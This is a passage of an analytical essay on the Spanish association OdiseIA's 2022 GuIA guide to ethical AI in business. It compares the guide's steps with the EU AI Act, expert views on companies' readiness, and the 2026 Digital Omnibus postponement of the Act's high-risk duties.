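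The team identified about 150 AI ethics initiatives around the world, studied 27 of them in detail and drew eight principles from them. It then linked the principles to related legislation and to technical tools, in many cases specifying the algorithm a company could use.

About 150 of the guide's 230 pages describe how Google, Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica approach the subject. OdiseIA's reason for including them was that other businesses build on the big technology companies' products. This is reasonable, and a company that already runs on Microsoft's software gains something from learning about Microsoft's tools. But two of these companies also sponsored the guide, so it is a poor source for a neutral comparison. PwC's free work was also good publicity among companies that might later pay for advice.

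### What a company should do, step by step

OdiseIA treated ethics as voluntary and as a higher bar than the law. It also thought ethics was insufficient without legislation, and told companies to be ready when the new rules arrived. For a given use of AI, its short list of steps runs roughly like this:

1. Choose the principles that matter most in the sector. A factory should worry about robustness and safety, a hospital about whether staff can explain the system's results.
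2. Estimate the harm if something goes wrong, by its severity, scale and likelihood. A bad film recommendation matters much less than a missed cancer.
3. Apply "ethical AI by design", which means training staff, working through a questionnaire with recommendations, using technical tools and setting up a governance model for the system's whole life cycle.
4. Decide what to do about the risks. If an unacceptable risk remains, the right course is not to use AI for that purpose.

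OdiseIA wrote that the ethical part ends there and that the law could then require a strict process before high-risk uses launch, with penalties for skipping it. It also suggested a certificate that a company had done everything possible to avoid unacceptable risks. Seventeen months later, OdiseIA and Deloitte won the contract for the national AI seal. The seal was already part of the government's AI strategy when OdiseIA wrote the guide, so the association was recommending something it could reasonably hope to work on.

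The steps match the final Act fairly well in spirit and less well in detail:

| GuIA's step | Closest duty in the Act | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose principles for the sector | Requirements for high-risk systems | Providers can't pick among the requirements |
| Estimate the harm | Risk management throughout the system's life | The company's estimate doesn't decide the tier |
| Train staff, ask set questions, organise governance | Staff knowledge of AI, quality management, human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems also need records that an authority can check |
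| Drop the use if the risk stays unacceptable | Any remaining risk must be acceptable | The Act bans some uses whatever the company concludes |

The second row could mislead a company. For example, a supermarket might decide that its hiring software poses little danger because a rejected cashier can apply elsewhere. Under the Act, that software is normally high-risk because Annex III lists staff selection.

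The short list also omits technical documentation, automatic logs and the conformity assessment. GuIA's main chapter pairs its principles with legislation, so the whole guide covers more law than the list does. Still, a full compliance manual was impossible in 2022 because the law was still being negotiated. A company starting now would do better with the non-binding guides from the Spanish sandbox, which AESIA bases on the final text.

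OdiseIA's timetable was also too early. It expected companies to have to start adapting within two years, but the first duties applied after three.

### Benjamins's advice

GuIA's steps look a lot like the method of Benjamins, OdiseIA's co-founder. On the MIT Sloan Management Review panel, he used the same three measures of harm and recommended a methodology called Responsible AI by Design. Belloto thanked him in the guide, so he probably contributed to the steps.

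Benjamins wanted companies to assess each use of AI separately and to keep monitoring its effects after launch. This included AI from outside suppliers, whether companies bought it as a product, built it into their own systems as open-source software or used it in the cloud. In an example from GuIA, a healthcare system that its developers have tested for bias can still go wrong if another, biased system supplies its data.

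Benjamins asked companies to do more than the Act requires when they buy tools. The Act leaves most of the checking of hiring software to the vendor, but Benjamins's approach would also have a supermarket assess the software itself before buying it.

He recommended tying all this to a company's existing environmental, social and governance (ESG) work. Most large companies already have an ESG team with a budget and targets, and he thought responsible AI was much more likely to succeed if it could draw on them. He said the technical AI teams in most companies had only a weak connection to the ESG staff, and he suggested appointing a temporary chief responsible AI officer to bring them together. He later held that title himself at Telefónica.

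He was less consistent about what should happen when a company finds a problem it can't fix. In one answer he said the system should not go into production, but in another he said the company should make an explicit, risk-based decision on whether to continue. GuIA gives the stricter answer, and so does the Act for high-risk systems, which providers may not sell unless the systems meet its requirements.

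### Does responsible AI hold back innovation?

Benjamins disagreed that responsible AI slows innovation. He argued that a company should consider the side effects of any new product, with or without AI. If it drops the projects that nobody should want, it has more money and staff for the good ones, so responsible AI could even speed up innovation.

This works if the company saves more on bad projects than it spends on the checks. That is plausible for a company like Telefónica, which can choose among many projects. But a start-up with ten employees and one product has no other project to move its money to and no ESG department to share the work. Much of the cost of documenting a system also stays the same however few customers it has. Benjamins gave no figures. He was also defending companies' own programmes, whereas a law adds the expense of proving to an authority that the company did the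 work.

In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Unión Europea's *Reglamento (UE) 2026/1744 del Parlamento Europeo y del Consejo* (2026), EU legislators have since accepted that strict duties on staff knowledge of AI created extra compliance work, above all for small companies. Providers and deployers, who previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, now have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. The legislators also extended a simplified form of quality management from the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized companies.

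Most small companies use AI for things like drafting emails and have few duties under the Act. The burden is heaviest for small providers of high-risk systems, such as a start-up that sells hiring software. Benjamins's reply is not very convincing for a company like that, although he is probably right about large companies with many projects.

### Would companies be ready?

In June 2024, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG asked their panel of experts whether organisations would be ready to meet the Act's requirements as they phased in over the next 12 months. *Organizations Face Challenges in Timely Compliance With the EU AI Act* reports that 47% disagreed, 33% were neutral and 20% agreed, and quotes 22 of the experts. The panel was selected, and the percentages reflect its members' opinions, so they don't measure how many companies were ready.

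Salazar said the bans would apply after six months, the rules for generative AI after twelve and the requirements for most high-risk systems after two years. The twelve-month rules cover general-purpose models, which is a slightly different category. Benjamins, who had left Telefónica and appeared only under OdiseIA's name, thought two years was "just about the minimum" and expected many organisations to struggle.

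The panel's question was a bit awkward because it covered only 12 months, and the most demanding duties fell outside that period. Some panellists seem to have answered a different question. Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW said that *full* compliance within a year looked impossible, especially for large organisations with many AI systems. Yan Chow of the software company Automation Anywhere worried about a six-month deadline for high-risk products, but that deadline applied to the bans. The 47% therefore probably includes people who doubted that companies could meet requirements that did not yet apply.

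The panellists also disagreed about who would struggle. Yasodara Cordova of the identity technology company Unico IDtech was most worried about small and medium-sized organisations. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore expected established companies with compliance teams to be fine. Their comments fit the problem with Benjamins's advice, which assumes a company already has people to do the work.

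Salazar gave a fuller explanation in a separate answer for MIT Sloan Management Review. She said that some leading technology companies and highly regulated sectors had begun to manage AI risk, but most organisations were still at an early stage. She blamed the lack of widely accepted standards for assessing AI risk, a shortage of people who understand both AI and risk management, and a tendency to underestimate how complex the risks are.

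Salazar also has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, since organisations that share her worries are potential customers for her company, Raight.ai. BCG has a similar interest, because it advises companies on responsible AI and helped write recommendations that they set up programmes for it. These interests are a reason to check the claims against other sources. Salazar's has some outside support, as legislators later gave the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

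### What happened to the deadlines

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the early phases began on schedule. The transparency duties followed on 2 August 2026, but without the protections against AI tools used in employment and migration, as de la Serna (2026), in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general*, reported. The Omnibus had postponed the high-risk duties:

| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
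| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans, and staff knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Mostly unchanged. Generative systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

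The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

The Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the main high-risk duties would have started. A cautious company therefore had to keep preparing for the original date almost until it arrived.

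The legislators said the technical standards, the alternative guidance and the national authorities were all late. They thought keeping the original deadline would endanger the effective application of the rules and could raise costs so much that the deadline was no longer justified. They also mentioned consultations in which businesses and others had asked for the rules to be easier to apply.

The delay alone doesn't prove that the panel's pessimists were right. Legislators moved the deadline before anyone had to meet it, so companies' readiness was never tested. They did so mainly because public bodies and standards organisations had not finished their work. A medical software company could have had its risk management and documentation in order and still lacked a standard to follow. Many companies may also have been unready, but proving that would take something like an audit of a representative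 sample in the summer of 2026.

Spain's sandbox offers a little evidence on Benjamins's estimate. The companies had free expert help and usually worked on a single system, and the programme still took about 14 months from selection to diplomas. A company with several high-risk systems and no such help could easily need two years. The late standards make his estimate harder to judge, because he presumably expected companies to know the detailed requirements for most of that time.

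The delay also gives companies 16 more months to qualify for an exemption from the high-risk rules. The rules don't apply to a system that is already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. If the start-up releases its hiring software in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements. The original Act had a similar exemption. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

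### Salazar and OdiseIA in 2026

Salazar still talks about AI mainly as something people should use more. The headline of Casado's (2026) interview with her, *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA): La humanidad desaparecerá, pero si no aprovecha la IA*, gives her view that humanity will disappear if it fails to take advantage of AI. She thinks the world can't deal with climate change or health crises without the best technology. This is an argument for adopting AI, and is weak evidence of any position on the Act or its delay.

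Two weeks later, on 5 October, OdiseIA (2026) addressed limits more directly when it launched a movement called OdiseIA4Human, with Salazar as spokesperson. It said that people first have to agree among themselves on which values to protect and which limits to set. It wanted less "paralysing fear", and it asked for ethics, responsibility and oversight to be part of AI from the design stage, much as it had told companies in GuIA four years earlier.
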